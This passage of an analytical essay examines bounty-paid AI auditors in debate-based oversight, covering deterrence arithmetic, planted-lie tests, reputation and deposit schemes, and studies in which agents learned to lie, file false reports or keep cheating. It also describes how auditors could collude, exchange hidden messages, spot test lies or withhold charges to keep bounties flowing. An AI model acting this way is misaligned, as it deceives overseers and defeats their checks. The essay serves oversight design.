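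In SearchQA, the main verifier rejected 8.8% of valid accusations and upheld 1.9% of invalid ones. Gemma-3-4B, used as the verifier instead, rejected 24.3% of valid ones, just within the limit. But these figures are averages, and the proof requires the limit to hold for every possible accusation. A verifier could stay within the limit on average and still far exceed it on accusations of misleading omission, which would give the agent a reason to specialise in such omissions.

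### Can a small chance of detection deter lying?

Karnofsky suggested penalising deception more heavily when it is harder to detect, and he thought that even a small rise in the chance of detection could make deception much less worthwhile. Two critics replied that this requires supervisors to know how often they miss each kind of deception. Suppose supervisors think they catch half of all cases and double a 1-point penalty to compensate, but actually catch only 5%. A lie that gains 1 point then carries an expected penalty of only 0.1 points, so lying is still worthwhile.

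Supervisors could make the penalty much larger, but they will sometimes penalise honest behaviour by mistake, so under extreme penalties the AI's safest option may be to do nothing useful. The critics also doubted that an AI would necessarily care about its reward.

The arithmetic supports their point about mistakes. For a lie that gains 1 point, the deterrence condition gives these results:

| Chance of penalty for a lie | Chance of penalty for an honest statement | Smallest penalty that deters | Average loss per honest statement |
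|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 20.4 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1% | 25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 4% | 100 | 4 |

A 1% error rate does little harm when the auditor proves most lies, but much more when it proves only one in twenty. Karnofsky's claim about small increases in detection can still be true. With a penalty of 25, each extra percentage point of detection lowers a liar's expected score by 0.25 points. But the increase helps only if successful false charges don't rise by a similar amount.

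Li and colleagues tested weaker verifiers on SearchQA, and their results bear closely on this dispute:

| Verifier | Deception caught | Invalid accusations upheld | Use of forbidden source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Without the program's text check | 97.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Without the text check, the monitor could win with evidence it had invented, so honest agents probably lost reward too, and the monitor deterred almost no deception even though it caught nearly all of it. Without step-by-step reasoning, invalid accusations posed no risk to honest agents, but a 12.9% chance of detection was too low to stop the cheating. By the deterrence formula, stopping it would require a penalty nearly eight times the gain. A penalty just above the maximum task reward is enough only when detection is close to certain,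 although Li and colleagues reason that any penalty above that reward will work.

The SOLiD-Defer result is compatible with the critics' argument. Deception stayed low even when the detector flagged half of truthful answers, but the detector also caught 99% of lies. On average, a truthful answer earned 0 and a lie earned −0.97, so honesty was still the better strategy. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the chance of detection is small. It also didn't measure usefulness, so the chatbot may have become more timid without anyone noticing.

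A low false-positive rate isn't enough either. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the classifier that caught 57% of lies flagged very few truthful answers, yet the chatbot learned to lie almost all the time. The important figure is the chance of detecting the lies a debater might switch to, which can be far below the average detection rate. An operator should therefore estimate detection rates separately for misquotations, omissions and other kinds of lie, and assume that debaters will find the kind the auditor is least likely to catch.

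### How an auditor could profit from more lies

Under Li and colleagues' scoring rule, the monitor can score above zero only when there is deception to expose, so its best possible score falls to zero if the agent becomes completely honest. A bounty likewise pays the auditor only when there is deception to find. An auditor that considered its future income would therefore have reason to do its job badly.

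A flat bounty can tempt the auditor to pursue trivial lies, because they are easier to prove. In an hour, an auditor might prove either sixty wrong page numbers or three misleading omissions. The operator could instead pay for each lie according to how much it influenced the verdict, but the auditor would then earn too little for finding lies that happened not to work.

An auditor could also profit by letting debaters continue to lie. Suppose debaters tell 20 lies in each round of training, gain 1 point per lie, and lose 2 points for each lie the auditor proves. If the auditor makes no false charges, lying stops gaining them points overall once it proves half of the lies. If it proves 18 in every round and the debaters become honest after five rounds, it earns 90 bounties. If it proves only nine, the debaters still gain by lying, and the auditor earns 900 bounties over a hundred rounds. Some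 English officers went further and lured people into crimes to collect the reward.

An auditor could also earn more by delaying its reports, for similar reasons. If Debater A repeats the same false claim about the bearings in many debates, and each repetition earns a new bounty, the auditor gains by letting the repetitions accumulate before reporting the lie. The SEC's percentage awards could also tempt human informants to wait, since a longer fraud may lead to a larger recovery. An operator could reduce this incentive by paying most for the first exposure of a lie and progressively less for repetitions.

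These calculations assume that the auditor's reward depends on what happens in later rounds. If training scores each record separately, the auditor can't increase its later rewards by withholding a charge. Li and colleagues' monitor was trained this way, which may be why their agents became honest even though honesty reduced the reward available to the monitor. But an operator could accidentally restore the incentive to withhold charges by running several auditors with different debaters and keeping the one that collected the most bounties. This might select an auditor that had left enough lies unpunished to keep the bounties coming, even if it hadn't planned to.

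An auditor might also avoid charging a debater with deception if the same trained model plays both roles. If the auditor's bounty is 1, the debater's penalty is 2, and training adds the two rewards together, a successful charge lowers the model's total reward by 1, so it would learn not to make one. Using separate rewards for each role or separately trained models avoids this particular problem.

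The available evidence doesn't suggest that similar models always protect each other. Li and colleagues apparently started the agent and monitor from the same model in most runs, and the updated monitor still exposed the agent. They also tested agents trained to find deception in their own reasoning. These agents stopped using the forbidden source in SearchQA but still deceived users in 74% to 88% of role-play answers. They could just as easily have failed to recognise their own deception as deliberately been lenient about it.

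### Collusion between capable AIs

Shared goals are a more serious problem because two models could have them without sharing weights or rewards. If the auditor and Debater A shared the goal of making an unsafe plan succeed, a bounty might not outweigh that goal for the auditor.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book warning against superintelligent AI, compares such schemes to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children pay anyone who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the children's treasure for themselves. Misaligned AIs would have an especially strong reason to cooperate with each other if people were using them to build an aligned superintelligence, because success would end their chance of taking control.

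It also poses a dilemma, because the monitor must be clever enough to understand the other AI's tricks but not so capable that people have to worry about it too. Karnofsky answers that a monitor needs only the abilities that let the other AI deceive people. This would help if developers could separate those abilities from the rest.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Karnofsky's site Cold Takes, offers a more hopeful analogy. An eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company asks the candidates to criticise one another, then needs to check only basic facts. The two stories differ mainly in whether the candidates can cooperate and whether the child stays in control of the job. Neither is evidence about how AIs would behave. The objection is strongest for AIs that could seize control of their rewards, and much weaker for an auditor that can only write charges about old transcripts.

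Before that point, ordinary incentives matter, and designers can make collusion less attractive. Suppose two models take turns as auditor and debater. An auditor that stays silent gives up a bounty of 1, but avoids a penalty of 2 in the next round if the other model stays silent in return. Silence is the better choice if the model gives the next round more than half the weight of the current one. A model that gives no weight to later rounds would always report.

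This is the argument for short-horizon, or "myopic", AI, which Karnofsky lists among the limited systems that might safely check others. But a short-horizon reward doesn't guarantee a short-horizon goal, because training responds only to the model's behavior. A model with long-term plans could report deception reliably until it faced a case that affected those plans.

Using models with different designs, abilities and goals should also make collusion harder, because they would be less able to predict each other and coordinate on a shared goal. But they may have been trained on much the same data, and a developer can't easily verify that their goals differ.

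Separate training removes shared rewards and opportunities to practise cooperating. The operator can also hide the models' identities and erase the auditor's memory after each record. But the operator can't cut off communication completely, because the auditor has to read what the debaters wrote. *If Anyone Builds It* maintains that models can already exchange hidden messages even when their developers trained them separately. Having another model paraphrase the transcript might disrupt such messages, but it would also remove the exact wording the auditor needs to prove a misquotation.

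Auditors could also compete for a fixed sum, divided according to how many lies each proves. If two auditors each prove ten lies in the same records, they receive half each. If one suppresses five of its charges, its share falls to a third and the other's rises to two thirds. The total payment no longer grows with the number of lies, so the auditors have less reason to keep debaters dishonest. They could still gain by padding their totals with trivial charges, and competition wouldn't help if both wanted the same debater to escape.

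## Who checks the auditor

An auditor that earns bounties also has reasons to mislead. It could flag an honest quotation as deceptive, or skim a tedious record and report that it found nothing. Debaters need an auditor because the judge can't always tell when they are lying, and the auditor needs a checker for the same reason. If that checker is another model, it needs a checker too. Li and colleagues stopped this chain of checkers by using a fixed verifier, but when they weakened the verifier, the agents kept cheating.

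A longer chain doesn't solve the problem if neighbours in it can make deals. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) assumes that the guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment. Suppose exposure would cost a bad auditor 10 and earn its checker 3. The auditor can pay the checker 5 to keep quiet, and both come out ahead. Strulovici concludes that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested closing the chain into a circle, so that the first party also checks the last, but this gives each guardian some power over its own checker. Models have no money to offer, but they could agree not to report each other.

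The chain therefore has to end at something that doesn't need an incentive to be right, such as an answer the operator already knows.

### Testing the auditor with known answers

The economist David Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that holds a monitor accountable for checking, even when checking takes effort that nobody else can see. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Some nights she secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't.

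Suppose Bob is paid 100 for a correct report, and he would give up 20 to avoid the effort of counting. If he counts, he is always right and ends up with 80. If he skips the count and reports that all is well, he earns 100 only on nights when Ann left the till alone. When she takes money on a share *m* of nights, skipping earns him an average of 100(1 − *m*), so counting is better for him if *m* is above 20%. For counting to be his best choice, Ann also has to leave the till alone on more than 20% of nights, because otherwise he could do at least as well by reporting a mismatch every time without looking.

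The more Ann pays, the less often she needs to test. At a wage of 400, she needs to take money on only 5% of nights. She can bring that share as close to zero as she likes by raising the wage, but she can't stop testing altogether. Rahman calls this kind of near-perfect solution virtual enforcement.

A debate operator can do the same by planting lies in copies of finished records. The verdict is already in, so the altered copy doesn't harm the debate. In the earlier example with 20 lies in 1,000 statements, the auditor filed no charges because too few of its suspicions would have been right. Adding about 21 planted lies would have made filing worthwhile, if the adjudicator ruled on them as accurately as on real ones. But the auditor would then also charge 49 honest statements, and the adjudicator would have to rule on all of them.

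Under Ann's contract, if a waiter steals on a night when she took nothing, Bob loses his wage for honestly reporting the mismatch. This flaw matters more in debate than in her restaurant, because an operator who counted every accusation as false unless it identified the planted lie would punish the auditor for finding a debater's own lies. The automatic score should cover only the planted lies and the statements that somebody has verified as true, and the adjudicator should rule on the rest. Verified honest statements take longer to produce than planted lies, because someone has to check a whole record for omissions instead of altering one sentence.

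Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. When screeners flag a fake item, they learn that it was a test, and the system records any they miss. Real bombs are so rare that without these tests, a screener could go a whole career without practice at spotting one, and the airport would know little about who was paying attention.

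TrueBit, a protocol for checking computations on the Ethereum blockchain, relies on the same idea. It pays a "solver" to do a long computation and lets "verifiers" challenge the result. Paying verifiers for every check would reward those who approved results without looking, but if they were paid only for finding mistakes, they would have nothing to earn once solvers became reliable and would stop checking. TrueBit therefore forces errors. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and about once in a thousand tasks the protocol pays it to submit the wrong one. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019) explains that fees from all tasks fill a jackpot that rewards verifiers who catch these errors. If checking one task costs 1, the jackpot has to be at least 1,000.

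Planted errors are an unreliable test if the checker can find out which errors are fake. In TrueBit, a solver that knows its error was forced could tip off a verifier, who would then collect the jackpot without checking anything. In debate, an auditor wouldn't need a tip-off if it could recognise planted lies by their style, as larger models began to do with CriticGPT's planted bugs. It could then work hard on the tests and neglect everything else, while still getting excellent test scores.

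One way to look for this is to compare the auditor's catch rate on planted lies with its rate on real lies that people found independently. If the auditor catches 95% of the planted misquotations and 60% of the real ones, the tests are probably too easy or too recognisable. The operator could also require proof of work on every record, such as a list of all quotations with the page where the auditor found each original. A program can check that list, but the list shows only that the auditor looked up the quotations, not whether it considered omissions.

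### A reply from the accused

The accused debater has a motive to expose a false charge, and it often knows which document it relied on. But it has the same motive to contest a true charge. Suppose Debater A loses 2 points if it concedes and has a 10% chance of escaping the penalty if it contests. It then loses only 1.8 points on average by contesting, so it will contest every charge, and the adjudicator could end up with a backlog like the one Medicare's appeals produced. An extra deduction of slightly more than 0.22 points for a failed defence would make conceding better. An innocent debater with an 80% chance of clearing itself would still lose fewer points on average by contesting.

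The accuser has to risk something too, and Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested several ways of arranging this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Their agents competed for rewards in three simulations: writing social media adverts, running rival chatbots and fishing a shared lake. Each simulation had written rules, and any agent could report another for breaking them. Half of the agents were "bad". In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In three others, they used prompts that ranged from telling the agents to win at all costs to explicitly telling them to abuse the reporting system.

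In the naive mechanism, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents soon used false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to, and some stated that motive in their reasoning. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake simulation, however, an agent that overfished left less for everyone, so even the bad agents gained by reporting real offenders, and their reports were mostly accurate.

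The second mechanism, Checked, sent each report to a small verifier model, Qwen3-0.6B, which read the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. The target could not reply. Checked protected honest agents better than the naive mechanism, but the reporter faced no penalty for a rejected report, so it could file another in the next round.

Backfire went further and removed the reporter whenever the verifier rejected its report. This punished a single mistake as severely as a campaign of false accusations. Honest agents sometimes misjudged a competitor, and the verifier sometimes rejected a good report, so the honest agents that reported most often were most at risk. If each honest report has a 10% chance of rejection, an agent that files seven has a 52% chance of removal.

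#### Penalties that grow with repetition

Ye and Steinhardt's final design, EscRepVote, never removes an agent for a false report. It lowers the agent's reputation, so that its later reports carry less weight. After *v* accurate and *f* false reports, reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Everyone starts at 2/3. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the verifier looks at the case when that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but one false report cuts its reputation to 1/3, and two such agents must then report the same target. An earlier version, RepVote, gave accurate and false reports equal weight. The difference is clearest in how many accurate reports an agent needs to regain its starting reputation:

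| False reports | Accurate reports needed, RepVote | Accurate reports needed, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent could keep filing false reports by filing two easy, accurate ones for each false one. An auditor could similarly offset false charges of concealment by proving trivial misquotations.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how much faster it removed bad agents than honest ones over 15 rounds. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

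| Mechanism | Adverts, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Lowest of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

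Backfire has both the best chatbot score and the worst result of any mechanism. Bad agents that flood the system with false reports get themselves removed, but when they are more careful, honest agents' mistakes cause most of the harm. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In the main comparison, the best mechanism removed half as many honest agents as the naive one while removing the same share of bad agents. In the advertising simulation, against agents that the researchers had told only to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed similar shares of bad agents by the end, but Backfire removed about twice as many honest ones.

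Small differences in the table don't mean much. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with four random seeds instead of eight, its score for adverts with fine-tuned agents was 3.40 rather than 2.76. A language model also decided which agents had really broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents.

EscRepVote would need changes before an operator could use it on an auditor that files thousands of charges. Its penalty keeps growing and never expires, so any auditor with a constant error rate eventually loses its reputation. An auditor that is wrong 1% of the time falls below its starting reputation after about 3,200 charges, which could hardly happen in simulations lasting 15 rounds. An operator could let old mistakes expire or keep a separate reputation for each type of charge. Separate reputations would also stop the auditor from offsetting false charges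 of concealment with correct charges of misquotation.

#### Deposits on both sides

Deposits are a more direct way to make accusers careful. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether a company that rents out computing power really ran the neural network its customer paid for. The company posts its result and a deposit. Anyone may rerun the network, post a deposit and challenge the result. The loser forfeits money, and a successful challenger receives a share.

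TAO also makes the accused's reply easy to judge. The company splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part where their results differ. They repeat this until only one operation is in dispute, which a formula or a small committee can check. With two parts per round, disputes over networks of 1,000 to 5,000 operations took 11 to 13 rounds. TrueBit narrows its disputes in a similar way, as Alice and Bob did in their argument about prime numbers.

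A charge of misquotation could work like this too. Debater A would have to say whether it disputes the wording in its own turn, the wording in the report, or the claim that the difference matters. The adjudicator would then rule only on that point. This would stop Debater A from obscuring a simple charge with a long speech. It wouldn't help with an obfuscated argument, because nobody can say which part contains the mistake.

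The sum a company forfeits for cheating has to meet the same deterrence condition as a debater's penalty, so it must be larger when false positives are more common. Yao and colleagues measured no false positives in their tests, and their check caught every attempt they made to tamper with the results. The check disputes only differences larger than the variation they had already measured for each operation across four types of graphics processor. The tighter version of a cruder check, based on theoretical rounding limits, let through up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B. These figures are good evidence for staking where both sides can rerun the same computation. An altered quotation is a similar case, but there is no measured range of normal variation for an evasive answer about bearings.

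Because volunteers may not turn up, TAO also audits results at random and charges users for the cost. If challenges and audits together cover 5% of results and miss one fraud in a thousand among those they check, the chance of catching a cheat is 4.995%. In the random audits, committee members share part of the forfeited deposit if they find fraud and receive a fee if they don't. Yao and colleagues require only that each payment cover a member's costs. If the share is larger than the fee, members earn more by convicting, so the committee has the same incentive problem as the auditor.

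For a model in training, a deposit is just a deduction from reward, so the filing condition applies unchanged. A limited supply of deposits would also force the auditor to choose among its charges. If it had three credits for each record and every charge tied one up, it would have to pick its three best charges, but it couldn't report a fourth lie.

### Several auditors, and the trouble with paying for agreement

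Three auditors that each miss 20% of lies would all miss the same lie 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If they were copies of one model and always missed the same lies, the figure would be 20%. Real auditors would probably fall somewhere in between, and the operator can't use their agreement alone to determine where.

How the operator pays auditors also matters. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng et al., 2026) describes SIGIL, a system for vetting "skills", the packages of instructions and tools that AI agents download. At least five auditors vote on whether each skill is safe. SIGIL weights their votes by reputation and approves the skill if the safe votes reach a threshold, such as 60%. An auditor that votes with the consensus earns up to the base reward, while one that votes against it loses twice the base reward. A newcomer can earn only a tenth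 of the base reward for agreeing but faces the full loss, so it must be more than 95% sure of matching the consensus to gain on average.

An auditor is rewarded for matching the other voters, so its best vote depends on how it expects them to vote. Suppose an auditor with full reputation is 90% sure that a debate record contains a subtle lie, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the others will miss it. If it earns 1 for matching them and loses 2 for differing, reporting the lie earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 on average, while calling the record honest earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Its 90% confidence that there is a lie doesn't affect either result. The auditor would be most likely to leave unreported the lies that only it could find, and finding those lies is the best reason for having a second auditor. A group of auditors could also agree to approve every record without reading it and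 collect the full reward each time.

Shen and colleagues argue that honest voting is the only stable strategy, but their proof assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. Under that assumption the consensus is always correct, so paying for agreement is the same as paying for truth. Their 600-round simulation rewards auditors directly for correct votes. Honest auditors grew their balance from 100 credits to 189, and the most dishonest ones lost everything. This shows that the penalties ruin bad auditors when votes are scored against the right answer, but it doesn't test what happens when most auditors make the same mistake.

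SIGIL can correct the consensus later. If new evidence leads to a second audit that reverses the first, everyone who approved the skill loses twice the base reward. The dissenters share 40% of that money, and the person who brought the evidence gets 30%. Suppose four auditors approve and one objects. The objector first loses 2 base rewards, then receives 3.2 if the decision is reversed, for a net gain of 1.2. Counting only these payments, objecting has a higher expected payoff than approving if the chance of reversal is above about 58%. With three approvals and two objections, each objector gets back only 1.2 of the 2 it lost, and the chance of reversal would have to exceed 94%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that dissenters may not recover their losses in such cases and add a reputation bonus to help.

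Combining different methods, which is separate from paying for agreement, did help in SIGIL's tests. SIGIL ran six scanners on 1,079 skills, 779 of them malicious, and approved a skill only if at least two thirds of the scanners called it safe. This reduced missed threats from 5.7% with the best single scanner to 1.5%, but it wrongly rejected 4.5% of harmless skills, while the best single scanner rejected none. That trade-off is good when most skills are malicious, but in a debate with 20 lies among 1,000 statements, the same rates would catch about one more lie and add 44 false charges. The comparison may also overstate the scanners' accuracy, because SIGIL used automated scans to help select and label the skills.

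An operator could avoid paying for agreement by giving each auditor a bounty only for charges that the adjudicator upholds. If two auditors find the same lie, the operator has to split the bounty or pay it twice, and outsiders may be tempted to enter one auditor under several names. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* prevents this by halving the total reward for each additional verifier and dividing what remains equally. If a lone verifier would receive 1,000, two would receive 250 each, so a verifier posing as two would halve its income. To pay three independent auditors 1,000 each under this rule, the operator would have to start with a total reward of 12,000. An operator that runs all its own auditors doesn't need the rule, because it knows how many there are.

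If two auditors read 1,000 records and disagree on 60, people can check those 60 first. They also need to check some records on which the auditors agree, because both auditors may have made the same mistake.

### Human rulings on a random sample

People can't rule on every charge, but they can rule on a random sample. If the sample is drawn after the auditor files its charges, the auditor can't prepare the sampled ones more carefully. Random sampling also avoids the main problem with the Medicare reversal rates, which were calculated from the findings that hospitals chose to appeal.

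Suppose people examine 200 charges and always rule correctly. The plausible range in the table is a standard 95% confidence interval for the false-charge rate across all the auditor's charges:

| False charges among 200 | Rate in the sample | Plausible range for all charges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 43% to 57% |

200 rulings are enough to distinguish a careful auditor from a reckless one, but not a 1% error rate from a 2% one. The uncertainty in the estimated error rate hardly depends on whether the auditor filed 10,000 charges or a million, and halving it takes about four times as many rulings. At five to fifty minutes each, 200 rulings would take one person between about two days and a month.

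The overall false-charge rate can also be low when the rate for one type of charge is high. If 190 of the 200 charges are for misquotation and 10 are for concealment, the true false-charge rate for concealment could still be 28% even if none of those 10 charges is false. The operator should sample each type separately and examine more charges of the rare, difficult types.

Checking a sample of the auditor's charges can't uncover the lies it missed. To find those, people would have to read uncharged statements, and most of their time would be wasted. If the auditor catches 18 of 20 lies in 1,000 statements, only about 0.2% of the uncharged statements are lies, and a random 200 would contain none about 65% of the time. Planting lies makes it possible to measure what the auditor misses with much less reading, as long as the planted lies resemble real ones.

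This assumes that people rule correctly on the auditor's charges. Suppose 30% of the charges are false but well written, and people wrongly uphold 80% of those while rejecting 5% of the true ones. They will reject only 9.5% of all charges, so the auditor's rate of false charges will look about a third as high as it is. A larger sample would reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

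The operator can test the people too, by mixing in charges whose answers it knows. If people uphold a share *a* of true charges and *b* of false ones, the corrected false-charge rate is

(share rejected − (1 − *a*)) / (*a* − *b*).

In this example, that is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 30%, the right answer. But the small denominator magnifies chance variation. With 200 rulings, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way, even if the operator knows *a* and *b* exactly. When people uphold true and false charges equally often, the denominator is zero and the rulings contain no information about the auditor.

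People might judge an auditor's accusation better with help from another model, such as one that argues against it. This could work if the second model reduces the dispute to a quotation or calculation that people can check. If they have to trust its judgment, the second model needs a checker too.

The operator has no sound basis for awarding a bounty on charges that people can't judge even with help. It could send such charges to researchers as leads, without changing any model's reward. But the debaters would then face no penalty for lies that people can't confirm, and training would push them toward such lies.
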